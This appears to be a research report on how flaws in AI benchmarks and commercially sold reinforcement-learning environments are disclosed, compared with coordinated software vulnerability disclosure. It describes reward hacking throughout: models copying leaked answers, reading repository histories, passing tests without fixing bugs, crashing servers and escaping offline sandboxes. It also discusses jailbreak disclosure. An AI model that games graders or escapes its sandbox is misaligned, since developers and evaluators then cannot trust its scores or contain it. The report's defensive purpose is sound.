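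OpenAI found evidence that models had seen SWE-bench Verified problems and solutions during training, a flaw that cannot easily be repaired. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI was warning all its rivals, but about a public test it no longer wanted to use.

### The US government evaluators' account

CAISI published its own findings in late 2025. It had language models flag suspicious behaviour in the records of past evaluations, and people confirmed each of the few successful cases of cheating it reported. In 40 Cybench tasks, GPT-5 found an answer or walkthrough online three times and o3 did so once. In 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice read a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. CAISI said failed attempts to cheat were much more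 common.

In CVE-Bench, a model must use a particular security vulnerability to cause some effect on a server. CAISI found that several models caused the effect in other ways. GPT-4o, for example, sent a server endless random data until it stopped responding. CVE-Bench's developers had recently released a new version that closed several such loopholes, along with a blog post explaining them. CAISI does not say whether it had told them about its own cases. It uses a non-public version with extra private tasks, so the new release could not automatically fix its copy. Someone at CAISI had to learn what had changed and make similar changes. An explanation of a flaw can be more useful than the corrected files to a user with a modified copy.

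CAISI advises evaluators to publish transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, so that others can find cheating the evaluator missed and check that everyone ran the test under the same conditions. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own runs allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which was right. CAISI wants benchmark developers to publish rules on matters like this, so that the research community can suggest changes when it finds a new loophole.

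An evaluator that cannot share everything, perhaps for commercial reasons, can publish the transcripts for a representative part of the test. If it can't do that either, it can describe its settings and how it looked for cheating. CAISI also recommends giving reviewers the intended solutions in a standard format, possibly only on request so that the answers stay out of training data.

CAISI followed its own advice by describing its review method in some detail. It started with model reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the results, and then narrowed the instructions to reduce false alarms. It combined the judgements of several models and used their disagreements to find unclear rules. The reviewers did best when each benchmark had its own list of concrete examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

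A developer that keeps its training transcripts secret could still share lists of forbidden shortcuts for its training environments. A specific enough list is nearly a set of flaw reports, but it only helps a recipient that has the same environment or one with the same kind of flaw.

### The audit of EVMbench

OpenAI released EVMbench with the investment firm Paradigm on 18 February 2026. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. It contains 120 vulnerabilities taken from 40 earlier audits. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, published a critical review of the benchmark twelve days after its release.

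OpenZeppelin's first complaint was that most of EVMbench's material came from public audits in 2024 and 2025. The best-performing models were trained on data up to mid-2025 or later, so their training data probably included some of the answers. EVMbench blocks web access during the test, but this doesn't remove answers a model has already memorised.

The reviewers then focused on audits from after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen. They concluded that at least four vulnerabilities listed as highly severe do not exist. One entry describes a trader cancelling an order twice to receive two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address from the order, and the program blocks cancellation of orders with no owner. Two other entries depend on a kind of arithmetic error that the contracts' programming language catches automatically.

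EVMbench's answer key lists an impossible double refund as a serious vulnerability, so a model that reports it matches the key, while a more careful model that rejects it appears to have missed something. If a developer used this key to grade a model in training, the model would learn to report vulnerabilities that do not exist. OpenZeppelin similarly warns that training on such data leads to more false alarms.

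OpenZeppelin does not say whether it contacted OpenAI before publishing, and its review reports no repairs. The company asks for a defined process for benchmark maintainers to reconsider disputed entries. It is developing its own AI security tools, so it had a commercial reason to demonstrate its expertise publicly. However, its explanations are detailed enough for other specialists to check, and publishing them let everyone using EVMbench see the objections at once.

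### Prime Intellect's disclosure

Prime Intellect, which runs the open Environments Hub, made a more careful disclosure in August 2026, after its researchers found that publicly available models could get web access in tests meant to be offline. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* describes whom the company told and what they changed.

Prime Intellect fixed the problem in verifiers, its own software for running environments, and Meridian Labs released similar fixes for two evaluation tools, Inspect and Inspect SWE. Before publishing, Prime Intellect also told several evaluation organisations about the problem, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a particular need to know because they test early versions of leading models with weaker safeguards.

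The researchers then looked for related weaknesses in inference frameworks, the software that runs a trained model and returns its answers. They found several that an attacker could have used to reach other systems, and reported them to the frameworks' makers. Prime Intellect says all the makers have since dealt with the problems. The makers of TensorRT LLM and NVIDIA Dynamo changed a default setting. SGLang's makers added an optional restriction, and vLLM already had an equivalent one. Operators using SGLang or vLLM therefore still had to learn of the problem and turn the restriction on. Prime Intellect advised operators to secure the systems they use for internal training as well as those open to the public.

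Prime Intellect does not say when it discovered the flaws or sent the private notices, so readers cannot tell how long the repairs took. It also does not list every organisation it told. Neither of the two evaluators it names is a large AI developer, although the fixes in shared tools would protect developers that installed them.

The company notes that reward hacks are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. It writes that people currently learn about common hacks from whoever happens to see a model using them, and it calls for "a broad exchange within the community" so that environments can be hardened quickly. Its own disclosure may have been easier to arrange than a report about a grader that accepts wrong answers, because part of the problem was a conventional security weakness, which software makers are used to receiving reports about.

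### How the routes compare

These cases used several routes:

| Finder and flaw | Who learned of it first | What is known about repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub user: history in SWE-bench | Maintainers and public together | Maintainers soon released new containers |
| CAIS: history and web access in SWE-Bench Pro | Harbor's maintainers, in public | CAIS contributed fixes, but official containers may be unpatched |
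| Abadji and colleagues: leaks in four benchmarks | Maintainers, in public | Poolside proposed fixes, with no outcome reported |
| OpenZeppelin: wrong entries in EVMbench | No earlier notice mentioned | None reported |
| Prime Intellect: web access in offline tests | Tool makers and some evaluators | Tool makers had released fixes by publication |
| Wang and colleagues: 219 flaws in ten benchmarks | No earlier notice in the main text | The researchers tested their own patches |

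Filing a public issue is quick, takes almost no effort and does not require the finder to know who uses the environment. It also leaves a permanent record that later users can search. But it reaches only people who are watching, and it describes the exploit before anyone has a fix. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* raises the concern that a published catalogue of exploits, together with an automated attacker, would make benchmarks easier to attack. Some people would use these to cheat. Terminal-Bench removed one company's agent from its leaderboard for containing encrypted solutions to the tasks.

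A private notice lets the maintainer fix the flaw before the exploit becomes widely known. However, the finder has to know whom to tell, and anyone not told stays exposed. Prime Intellect reduced this problem by telling the makers of shared tools, whose updates reach users it could not have identified. It then published its findings, which gave everyone else a reason to install the updates. Of the routes in the table, this combination protects the most people but takes the most work. It suits a flaw in a popular harness better than a mistake in one task.

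A research paper is best at explaining a pattern that recurs in many environments. Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions and released BenchJack for others to use. Both can help someone building a new environment, unlike a bug report about an old benchmark. However, a paper can take months to prepare, and maintainers may not fix the flaws it describes.

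Even maintainers who are looking for flaws can miss some. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed problems that a review had found in about 30% of the previous version's tasks. Rajan later identified four wrong solutions that the older version had accepted, and the new version had fixed none of the underlying flaws. Someone who finds a flaw can make a repair more likely by sending both a description and a test that accepts the correct solution and rejects the wrong one. The maintainer can then run the test to check the diagnosis.

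### Why the known cases are mostly public

Public benchmarks are easier to inspect and discuss than privately sold environments. Anyone can download SWE-bench, read its setup script and open an issue, and no contract forbids users from describing its flaws. The discussion and fixes stay online, even for small corrections. If a buyer emailed the spreadsheet vendor about its error message and the vendor fixed it the next day, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

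People also have more to gain from exposing a bad benchmark. Exposing a flaw can remove an undeserved advantage from a competitor's score. Researchers can publish their findings, and companies can show customers that they test more rigorously than others. For instance, Cursor used its stricter harness to argue for benchmarks based on private code, such as its own CursorBench.

Rivalry can instead discourage developers from reporting flaws in a training environment. Frequent reports of flaws in benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that developers would report flaws in commercial training environments. They do show that maintainers can understand such reports and act on them, sometimes quickly.

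### Environments sold privately

There appears to be no public account of a vendor telling its other customers about a flaw that one customer found, or of one customer warning another directly. Epoch AI's interviewees described repeated checking, but this could happen entirely between a vendor and each buyer.

*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, is the closest thing to a public warning from the buyer's side. It lists common mistakes. One example is a simulated customer-support job that rewards the model for marking a request as resolved, whether or not it has solved the customer's problem. Another is a coding task whose tests a model can pass by writing the expected outputs into its program. The examples don't identify any vendor, so other companies can learn from them without anyone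 revealing a confidential product. But a developer that owns one of the flawed environments could not tell that from the list.

Auriel W also says that a buyer's researchers usually throw a bad environment away. This protects that buyer from further damage, but it helps other customers only if someone tells the vendor why the environment was useless and the vendor passes the explanation on.

Vendors could be passing on warnings without any becoming public, so the lack of a public case is little evidence either way. If vendors passed on ten warnings a year and each had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, compared with 100% if vendors passed on no warnings at all.

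## How far software vulnerability disclosure is a model

Software companies already use coordinated vulnerability disclosure to warn one another about defects. The finder reports a weakness privately, the software's maker gets time to repair it, and the details then become public. AI developers use this routine too. For example, Anthropic (2026) has Claude search widely used open-source software for vulnerabilities and notifies the maintainers privately before publishing details. Prime Intellect could follow the same routine because part of what it found was an ordinary security weakness. But the routine is designed for outside attackers, and most environment flaws, such as a leaking spreadsheet, are exploited by the developer's own model.

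### Reporting a flaw to one supplier

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web server reveals its password file to anyone who requests a certain malformed address. The researcher sends the address to the company that makes the server. The company uses it to confirm the problem and decides how urgent the problem is compared with other reports. Its programmers write and test a patch, and the researcher may check that the patch works. The company and the researcher then publish an advisory. The process ends when operators install the patch, because it protects only those who do.

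The embargo is the period between the report and the advisory. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, when Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, recommends a reasonable embargo unless the flaw is already public or attackers are using it, in *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything immediately.

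A flaw also usually gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that two companies can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. Without a number, companies can miss a fix. FIRST gives the example of a defect in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that programmers fixed in June 2015 but nobody recognised as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that had adopted the whole new release were safe eleven months earlier than companies that copied only the fixes that had CVE numbers. If the spreadsheet vendor repaired its error message without telling anyone, a buyer with a modified copy could miss the repair in the same way.

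The international standard for suppliers is ISO/IEC 29147, whose American edition is ANSI's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2019). It covers how a supplier receives reports and what goes into an advisory, such as the affected products, impact, severity and remedy. It defines a vulnerability as behaviour or conditions that violate "an implicit or explicit security policy". On a generous reading, this includes the spreadsheet leak, since the vendor surely meant to keep the stored totals from the model. But the standard also describes attackers who compromise a system, whereas a model that types a number into a cell is using the program as its makers intended.

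### One flaw in many products

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two ways a flaw can affect many suppliers. In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component. One company writes the fix, and every company downstream has to build it into its own product and pass it on. In a horizontal supply chain, several companies have made the same mistake in separate code, so each has to write its own fix.

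Environment flaws spread both vertically and horizontally. The leak in the spreadsheet program spreads vertically if another company builds its own tasks on that program. The solutions left in repository histories are a horizontal case, because separate teams made the same mistake.

Each extra link in a vertical chain makes it less likely that the fix arrives promptly. If three companies in a row each have an 80% chance of passing it on in time, the chance that it reaches the end of the chain in time is 0.8³, or 51%. Horizontal cases are rarer in ordinary software and harder to coordinate. CERT/CC once found more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to protect their internet connections properly, partly because programmers had repeated the same errors. It had to deal with thousands of suppliers.

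Such flaws can survive for years after someone has understood them. FIRST describes httpoxy, a weakness in how web servers pass information to programs. It was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times, but nobody investigated it widely until attackers used it in 2016. Among the reasons FIRST gives for such delays are that some suppliers don't know who else uses the same technology, and others keep quiet to gain an advantage over competitors. Software disclosure customs have therefore only partly solved the old problem of rivalry between suppliers.

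A coordinator can help when many suppliers have the flaw or one of them does not answer. It takes a single report, identifies the other affected suppliers, passes the report to them and negotiates a common publication date. FIRST recommends using one especially when a finder has told one supplier and cannot tell who else uses the component. Treating suppliers fairly is still difficult, and CERT/CC says a coordinator is almost certain either to miss a downstream supplier or to keep suppliers that are ready waiting for slower ones.

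FIRST also says that a flaw needs no coordination if nobody outside the company uses the product, unless similar products may share the flaw or it is a new kind of weakness. An environment sold exclusively to one buyer fits this case, and the same exceptions apply.

### Where the steps carry over

Most of the technical steps suit the spreadsheet well. The difficulties arise over who learns of the flaw and when:

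| Step | What it would mean for the leaking spreadsheet | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder sends the vendor the cell, a wrong number and the message that appears | Well |
| Confirmation | The vendor enters the number and sees the stored total | Well, unless a language model does the grading |
| Repair | The vendor removes the debugging aid and checks that correct answers still score | Well |
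| Embargo | Other buyers go on training while they wait | Badly |
| Identifier | A number lets buyers match the warning to their own copy | Well, but no established catalogue covers training environments |
| Publication | An advisory names a confidential product and may describe an exploit that models can learn | Badly |
| Deployment | Buyers update their copies, but some models have already learned to copy | Partly |

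Exploitable flaws in environments are easier to confirm than most flaws in AI models. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, so one bad output proves little. For example, a spam filter that misses a single email is working normally. The spreadsheet program displays the answer every time, so its flaw is easy to reproduce.

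This advantage disappears if the grader is a language model. Suppose the vendor states that its grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a developer finds that it accepted 6 out of 200. A grader with a true error rate of 1% would accept six or more about 1.6% of the time, so the report deserves attention but does not prove that the stated rate is wrong. The report is much stronger if the developer can show that adding a certain phrase makes the grader accept nearly every wrong answer. Cattell and colleagues draw the same distinction for spam filters, where a reliable way around the filter is far more useful to its maker than a collection of missed spam emails.

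### Embargoes when the exploiter is a model in training

A software embargo keeps a flaw from attackers until users have a patch. Users also stay uninformed during that time, but this drawback is reasonable because an early announcement would help attackers.

In the environment market, the users are the other developers, and the exploiters are their own models. A developer gains nothing from knowing how to cheat in its own training, so it cannot misuse an early warning. Withholding the warning, however, does harm. Suppose the spreadsheet's two other buyers each begin training on it at a random point in a 90-day quarter. If the vendor takes 45 days to repair the program and tells nobody until then, each buyer has a 50% chance of starting before the repair, and there is a 75% chance that at least one does.

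The other buyers can also protect themselves before the flaw is repaired. A developer can drop 300 office tasks from its training in an afternoon and restore them later, whereas a company cannot easily switch off a web server its customers depend on. The vendor could therefore warn every buyer on the first day, with a notice as short as "stop using the office tasks in version 3.2", and send the repair when it is ready. FIRST describes a similar preliminary notice for software, which names the product and the worst possible impact but gives no hint of how to exploit the flaw. OpenSSL's programmers did this in April 2016, when they announced five days ahead that fixes for serious defects were coming.

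An ordinary embargo still makes sense for two kinds of environment flaw. If the exploit lets a model escape its sandbox and reach other systems, human attackers might use it too. If the environment is also a public benchmark, a company could use the exploit to raise its leaderboard score.

### Models that have already learned the exploit

Patching a web server stops the malformed address from working, but it does not remove an intruder who got in earlier, so software users sometimes also have to look for past damage. This is necessary much more often after an environment flaw, because every developer that trains on a leaking task exposes its model to the leak many times, while most operators of a vulnerable server are never attacked.

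The only sure way to undo the training is to return to a copy of the model saved before it trained on the flawed environment. Suppose a developer plans 2,000 training steps, saves a copy every 200 steps and installs the leaking version at step 900. If it learns of the leak at step 1,000, it can go back to the copy from step 800 and lose 200 steps, a tenth of the run. If it learns at step 2,000, it loses 1,200 steps, or 60%. At that point, many developers would probably accept the damage or try to train the behavior away.

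An environment warning therefore needs some information that a software advisory can often leave out. The recipient has to know which version introduced the flaw, and when, to work out which models trained on the flawed versions. It also needs a way to find the exploit in saved records that it might train on again. In the spreadsheet example, it would search for a wrong entry followed by the figure from the error message.

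### Warning customers whose names are secret

Software suppliers often don't know all their users either. But they can publish an advisory that names the product, and anyone who runs it will recognise the name. A standard naming scheme for products, which Cattell and colleagues describe as a companion to the CVE catalogue, lets organisations quickly check whether an advisory applies to them.

A privately sold environment that imitates an office program may have no public name, and its buyers may have promised not to discuss it. An advisory that named the product and its vendor would reveal part of what those buyers train on. Describing only the behaviour, such as "a simulated spreadsheet reveals stored totals in error messages", would protect confidentiality, but each developer would then have to search all its environments for the flaw.

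The vendor can avoid this choice by writing to its customers directly. FIRST advises suppliers to set up trusted channels and confidentiality agreements with their downstream customers in advance. It also suggests that groups that share vulnerability reports could expel members who leak them. A confidentiality agreement can make sharing easier, provided it covers everyone who needs the warning. In the environment market, the usual confidentiality clause covers only the vendor and one buyer.

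The customs of open-source software apply with little change to openly published environments. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to set up a place to receive reports, a private way to develop patches and a list of parties to notify during an embargo. The maintainer of a public task collection could do the same. Developers that train on the collection could ask to join the list, but few may want to because that would reveal what they train on.

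### One flaw, different severity for each buyer

Security teams score the severity of vulnerabilities so that users know which patches to install first. A single severity score for an environment flaw would mislead some developers, because the damage depends on how each developer uses the environment and how its model behaves.

Suppose three developers own the leaking spreadsheet with its 300 tasks, and each makes 64 attempts per task. The first developer's model copies the answer in 30% of attempts and is rewarded 5,760 times for it. The second developer's model copies it in 0.5% of attempts, or 96 times. The third developer bought the program with a different grader, which also checks that the cell contains a working formula, so its model gets no reward for copying. The finder can tell the others how many tasks leak and how easy the leak is to use, but only the recipients know how many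 attempts they make, how often their models copy the answer, and whether their graders reward it.

A draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, deals with a similar problem. Anthropic published it after restoring access to Claude Fable 5. The scale adds up scores on four axes: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first axis gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. In one example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would rate zero today because every security scanner detects it.

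The four axes translate fairly naturally to environments. The first becomes the undeserved reward an exploit earns, the second the number of tasks it works on, the third the number of steps the model must take, and the fourth the chance that a model stumbles on it. The spreadsheet leak would score high on all four. But a combined score would not show whether the exploit tampers with the grader or only uses a figure the program displays, and that difference matters for the model's later behaviour. It is safer to state the facts separately and let each recipient judge.

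### The hazard of publishing exploits

A published software flaw becomes less dangerous as users install the patch. An attacker who reads about it a year later will find few servers still vulnerable. But a published description of an exploit in a reinforcement-learning environment can remain hazardous after every buyer has repaired the task, because developers train models on text from the internet. A model trained on that text may try the exploit, or something like it, in environments that nobody has repaired.

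After EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of known exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar exploits unprompted, but Qwen 3 32B rarely did. The training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Some models managed a few exploits only after the training, such as replacing part of the program under test with a fake. The examples therefore mainly increased the models' readiness to cheat and added less to what they could do.

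This supports some caution about publishing successful exploits, but it does not show that a bug report would have the same effect. EleutherAI trained its models on 371 examples, ten times each, in a run that included no other data. A bug report would be a tiny fraction of a large model's training text, and it describes the exploit as a defect instead of a good answer. Closer evidence comes from models trained on documents about cheating, where the effect depended on the documents' content.

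Secrecy also has drawbacks. Nobody can privately notify every team that might build coding tasks from repositories, so a flaw shared across such tasks needs public discussion. The public report about git history in SWE-bench also let other evaluators search their own records for the same problem. And if capable models can already find many exploits when asked, withholding the general idea offers little protection.

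A reasonable compromise is to publish the mistake and a way to test for it, but keep the working exploit and records of models using it private. Advice such as "Make sure error messages cannot reveal the stored answers" helps a builder a great deal and gives a model little to imitate. The protection is modest, because someone could still reconstruct the exploit from the advice. Affected developers should hear about an environment flaw immediately, whereas software users usually have to wait for the details. The public usually gets all the details of a software flaw eventually, but some details of an environment flaw may never need to be public.

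### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems

Several researchers have tried to extend software vulnerability disclosure to AI, mostly for finished models. Cattell and colleagues propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope" of a model's design, so a flaw need not involve an attacker. The model's maker would publish a card stating what the system is for and which known problems it does not plan to fix. An independent panel would settle disputes between finders and makers, and could examine confidential evidence without a public argument. Software would automatically check that a reported flaw exists and test later versions in case it returned.

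The definition suits environments well, because reward hacking also depends on what someone intended. A card for the spreadsheet could state that the revenue task is meant to teach adding up a column and that the correct column is revenue before refunds. That would settle in advance what counts as cheating and what counts as misreading the instruction. Automatic retesting would be even more useful, because repairs to environments often fail. The panel is harder to justify, because a dispute over one task that cost $2,000 could easily use more than $2,000 of expert time. It would be worthwhile only for flaws that affect many tasks or many buyers.

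*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a 2025 proposal by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, focuses on flaws that affect several AI systems, which it calls transferable. It explains that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, yet researchers tend to tell only one developer or nobody. Under the proposal, a standard report would identify the system, the time, the policy violated and the steps to reproduce the flaw, along with a description. For flaws in a model's outputs, it would also give the frequency of the bad output. AI developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and a Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected. Possible recipients include data providers, a group that arguably includes environment vendors.

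In 2026 some of the same researchers built FLARE-AI, a working form for reporting flaws in AI systems (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. People who report flaws wanted short forms and those who receive the reports wanted detailed ones, so FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers many optional ones. It produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests where to send it.

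Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand can take a day or more. Their reporting system was still a demonstration when it opened in July, and it delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff can arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

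FLARE-AI chooses recipients partly from the name of the affected AI system. That works for a flaw in ChatGPT, whose maker is well known, but there is no public record of who has bought a private spreadsheet program. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work any flaws that spread through shared training data. They also warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping reports, so it cannot detect when two developers have reported the same environment. Its report format is already useful for environment flaws, but routing the reports would require information that vendors keep secret.

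### The dispute over jailbreak disclosure

The 2026 debate about jailbreaks is more directly relevant to contracts. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but a finder who signs a confidentiality agreement with one company may be unable to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, compare two Anthropic programmes. The first covers jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, and forbids participants to disclose flaws without consent, even after they are repaired. The second covers jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly lets finders report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

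Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to how dangerous the two kinds of jailbreak are, since the cybersecurity programme followed the US government's intervention over Fable 5. They want confidentiality agreements to allow reports to governments and other affected developers, and eventually an independent organisation that would notify all of them at once. They also suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them. An environment vendor could have the same fear if a customer's model caused harm after the vendor was warned.

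Other Anthropic terms differ on when researchers should tell other organisations about a vulnerability. Its responsible disclosure policy asks researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to Anthropic and each of the other organisations. Its bug bounty, which pays for findings, asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability without Anthropic's written permission. A researcher who found a shared flaw would have to work out which terms applied before warning the other organisations.

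Project Glasswing is a closer parallel to the environment market because the finders are companies with contracts. Its partners use Anthropic's Mythos model to search for software vulnerabilities. According to Techzine, the partners themselves initially asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the agreements so that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators and open-source maintainers, as long as they did so responsibly. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, the change allowed JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, to formally warn smaller banks. The article quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer as saying that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

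The change shows that a company can relax such terms without a new law, even after its partners have asked for secrecy. An environment contract could similarly let a buyer describe a defect to anyone else who lawfully holds the product. But developers have less incentive to share what they find. A bank that warns other banks about a vulnerability in common software protects the financial system it depends on, whereas a developer that warns a rival about a bad training task may only help the rival build a better model. The developer may also prefer that nobody learns it owned the environment, while outsiders who find jailbreaks often want public credit.

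### A sample report

A report on the spreadsheet leak can follow the software model closely if it separates what the vendor needs from what others need. The details below are invented. The last column shows whether the vendor should pass each entry on to other buyers.

| Field | Entry | Pass on? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | Flaw 1, 5 December 2026 | Yes |
| Sender | A customer whose identity the vendor keeps confidential | No |
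| Product | Office simulator, versions 3.0 to 3.2, with the standard grader; 3.0 came out on 1 September | Yes |
| Location | The routine that writes error messages, first noticed in the revenue task at cell F14 | Yes |
| Conditions | The debugging aid is on and the model enters any wrong number | Yes |
| Intended behaviour | The model adds up the northern region's revenue | Yes |
| Evidence | Entering 1 displayed the stored total in 20 of 20 tries, and entering that total scored full marks. The same thing happened in 12 of 12 tasks chosen at random | Yes |
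| Severity | Full marks without the work, after one wrong entry. The flaw probably affects most of the 300 tasks but gives no access to anything outside them | Yes |
| Immediate protection | Stop training on these versions' office tasks | Yes, on the first day |
| Repair and test | Remove the debugging aid. A wrong entry must then reveal no stored figure, and the correct total must still score | Yes, when ready |
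| Earlier training | Search saved attempts for a wrong entry followed by the displayed figure | Yes |
| Already public? | No | Yes |
| Possible recipients | All holders of these versions, and companies that have built products on them | No, the vendor keeps the list |
| Permission | The vendor may forward the marked entries and use the report to repair every customer's copy | No |

Buyers can use the evidence entry to estimate roughly how many tasks have the flaw. If a share p of the tasks leak, the chance that 12 randomly chosen tasks all leak is p¹². That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.78, so the finder can be fairly confident that at least 78% of the tasks, or around 230, have the leak. Checking 12 tasks takes perhaps an hour, and the other buyers can use the result to decide whether to drop one task or the whole product.

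The sender leaves out its model's name, its pass rates and other details of its training, which the vendor does not need. It also leaves out its records of the model copying the answer, because these could end up in training data. If the exploit had required a long series of unusual steps, the sender might have had to supply a shortened record or offer a demonstration.

The entry on whether the flaw is already public takes only one word. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients consider this information critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the 12 systems they surveyed collect it. Buyers of an environment can also use it to judge whether future models may have been trained on descriptions of the exploit.

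## Possible channels for reporting flaws across the industry

Even a well-written report of the spreadsheet leak needs a way to reach the two other buyers. Rival developers can already share safety information through one channel, the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement, but it was written with attacks on models in mind. The other possible channels are either proposals or practices from other industries that the environment market could adopt.

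### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they may share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses that may compromise "the safety, security, or intended functionality of frontier AI models", such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
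- threats, meaning attempts to access or manipulate models without permission
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon

Only the category of weaknesses could plausibly include the spreadsheet leak. The defect is in the task, but training turns it into a fault in the model, which learns to copy figures instead of adding them up as its developer intended. Data poisoning works in a similar way, except that an attacker plants the bad data. However, all the Forum's examples of weaknesses involve someone attacking a model or bypassing its safeguards. The Forum also describes the agreement as narrow and aimed at managing risks to national security and public safety.

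A recipient may use what it learns only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine: detecting threats, developing models safely, responding to incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, safety guidance, monitoring, and assessing vulnerabilities. Nearly every entry is restricted to safety or security. Repairing the spreadsheet is arguably safe development, because the developer stops rewarding its model for cheating, but the developer also benefits commercially from a model that is better at office work.

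| Term of the agreement | The spreadsheet leak | An exploit that escapes the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness that may compromise a model's safety, security or function | Arguable | Probably |
| Risk to national security or public safety | Unlikely by itself | Plausible |
| Use for safety or security only | Partly | Yes |
| Sender and recipient are both members | Depends on the buyers | Depends on the buyers |

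These answers rely on the Forum's public summaries, and the signed agreement may be clearer. If it is not, the members could resolve this by adding repairing training environments to the list of permitted uses.

Members have already used the agreement for a problem that its published examples do not mention. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that three members were using the Forum to share signs of distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. But lawyers limited this cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

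A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would protect some of this cooperation from competition law. It lists six security risks and explicitly includes those that arise during training. The listed risk closest to an environment flaw is a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee or disable AI. A flaw that taught models to disable their monitors might qualify, but the spreadsheet leak would not. A company relying on the bill would also have to prove that it acted exclusively to address a listed risk.

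Membership is a bigger obstacle than the wording. Environment vendors are outside the Forum, as are SpaceXAI, all start-ups and the Chinese developers. Suppose the finder is a member and two of nine other developers own the spreadsheet, with each pair equally likely. Five of the nine are members. The chance that both owners are members is (5 × 4)/(9 × 8), or 28%, and the chance that neither is (4 × 3)/(9 × 8), or 17%. Large developers probably buy more environments than small ones, so the real coverage may be better. The finder would also need the vendor's permission, because an agreement among Forum members cannot release the finder from its contract with the vendor.

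The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Wider sharing would help with flaws in public collections and shared harnesses, which no vendor controls. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. It could do the same for a developer about to publish a list of environment flaws.

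The members would have to be selective about what they share. In its May brief, the Forum warns against burdening participants with information that lacks context or relevance. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes during a single training run. If each of the six members shared 300 fixes, every member would receive 1,500 from the others and need 375 hours to review them at 15 minutes each. Most of those fixes would concern environments the recipient had never used.

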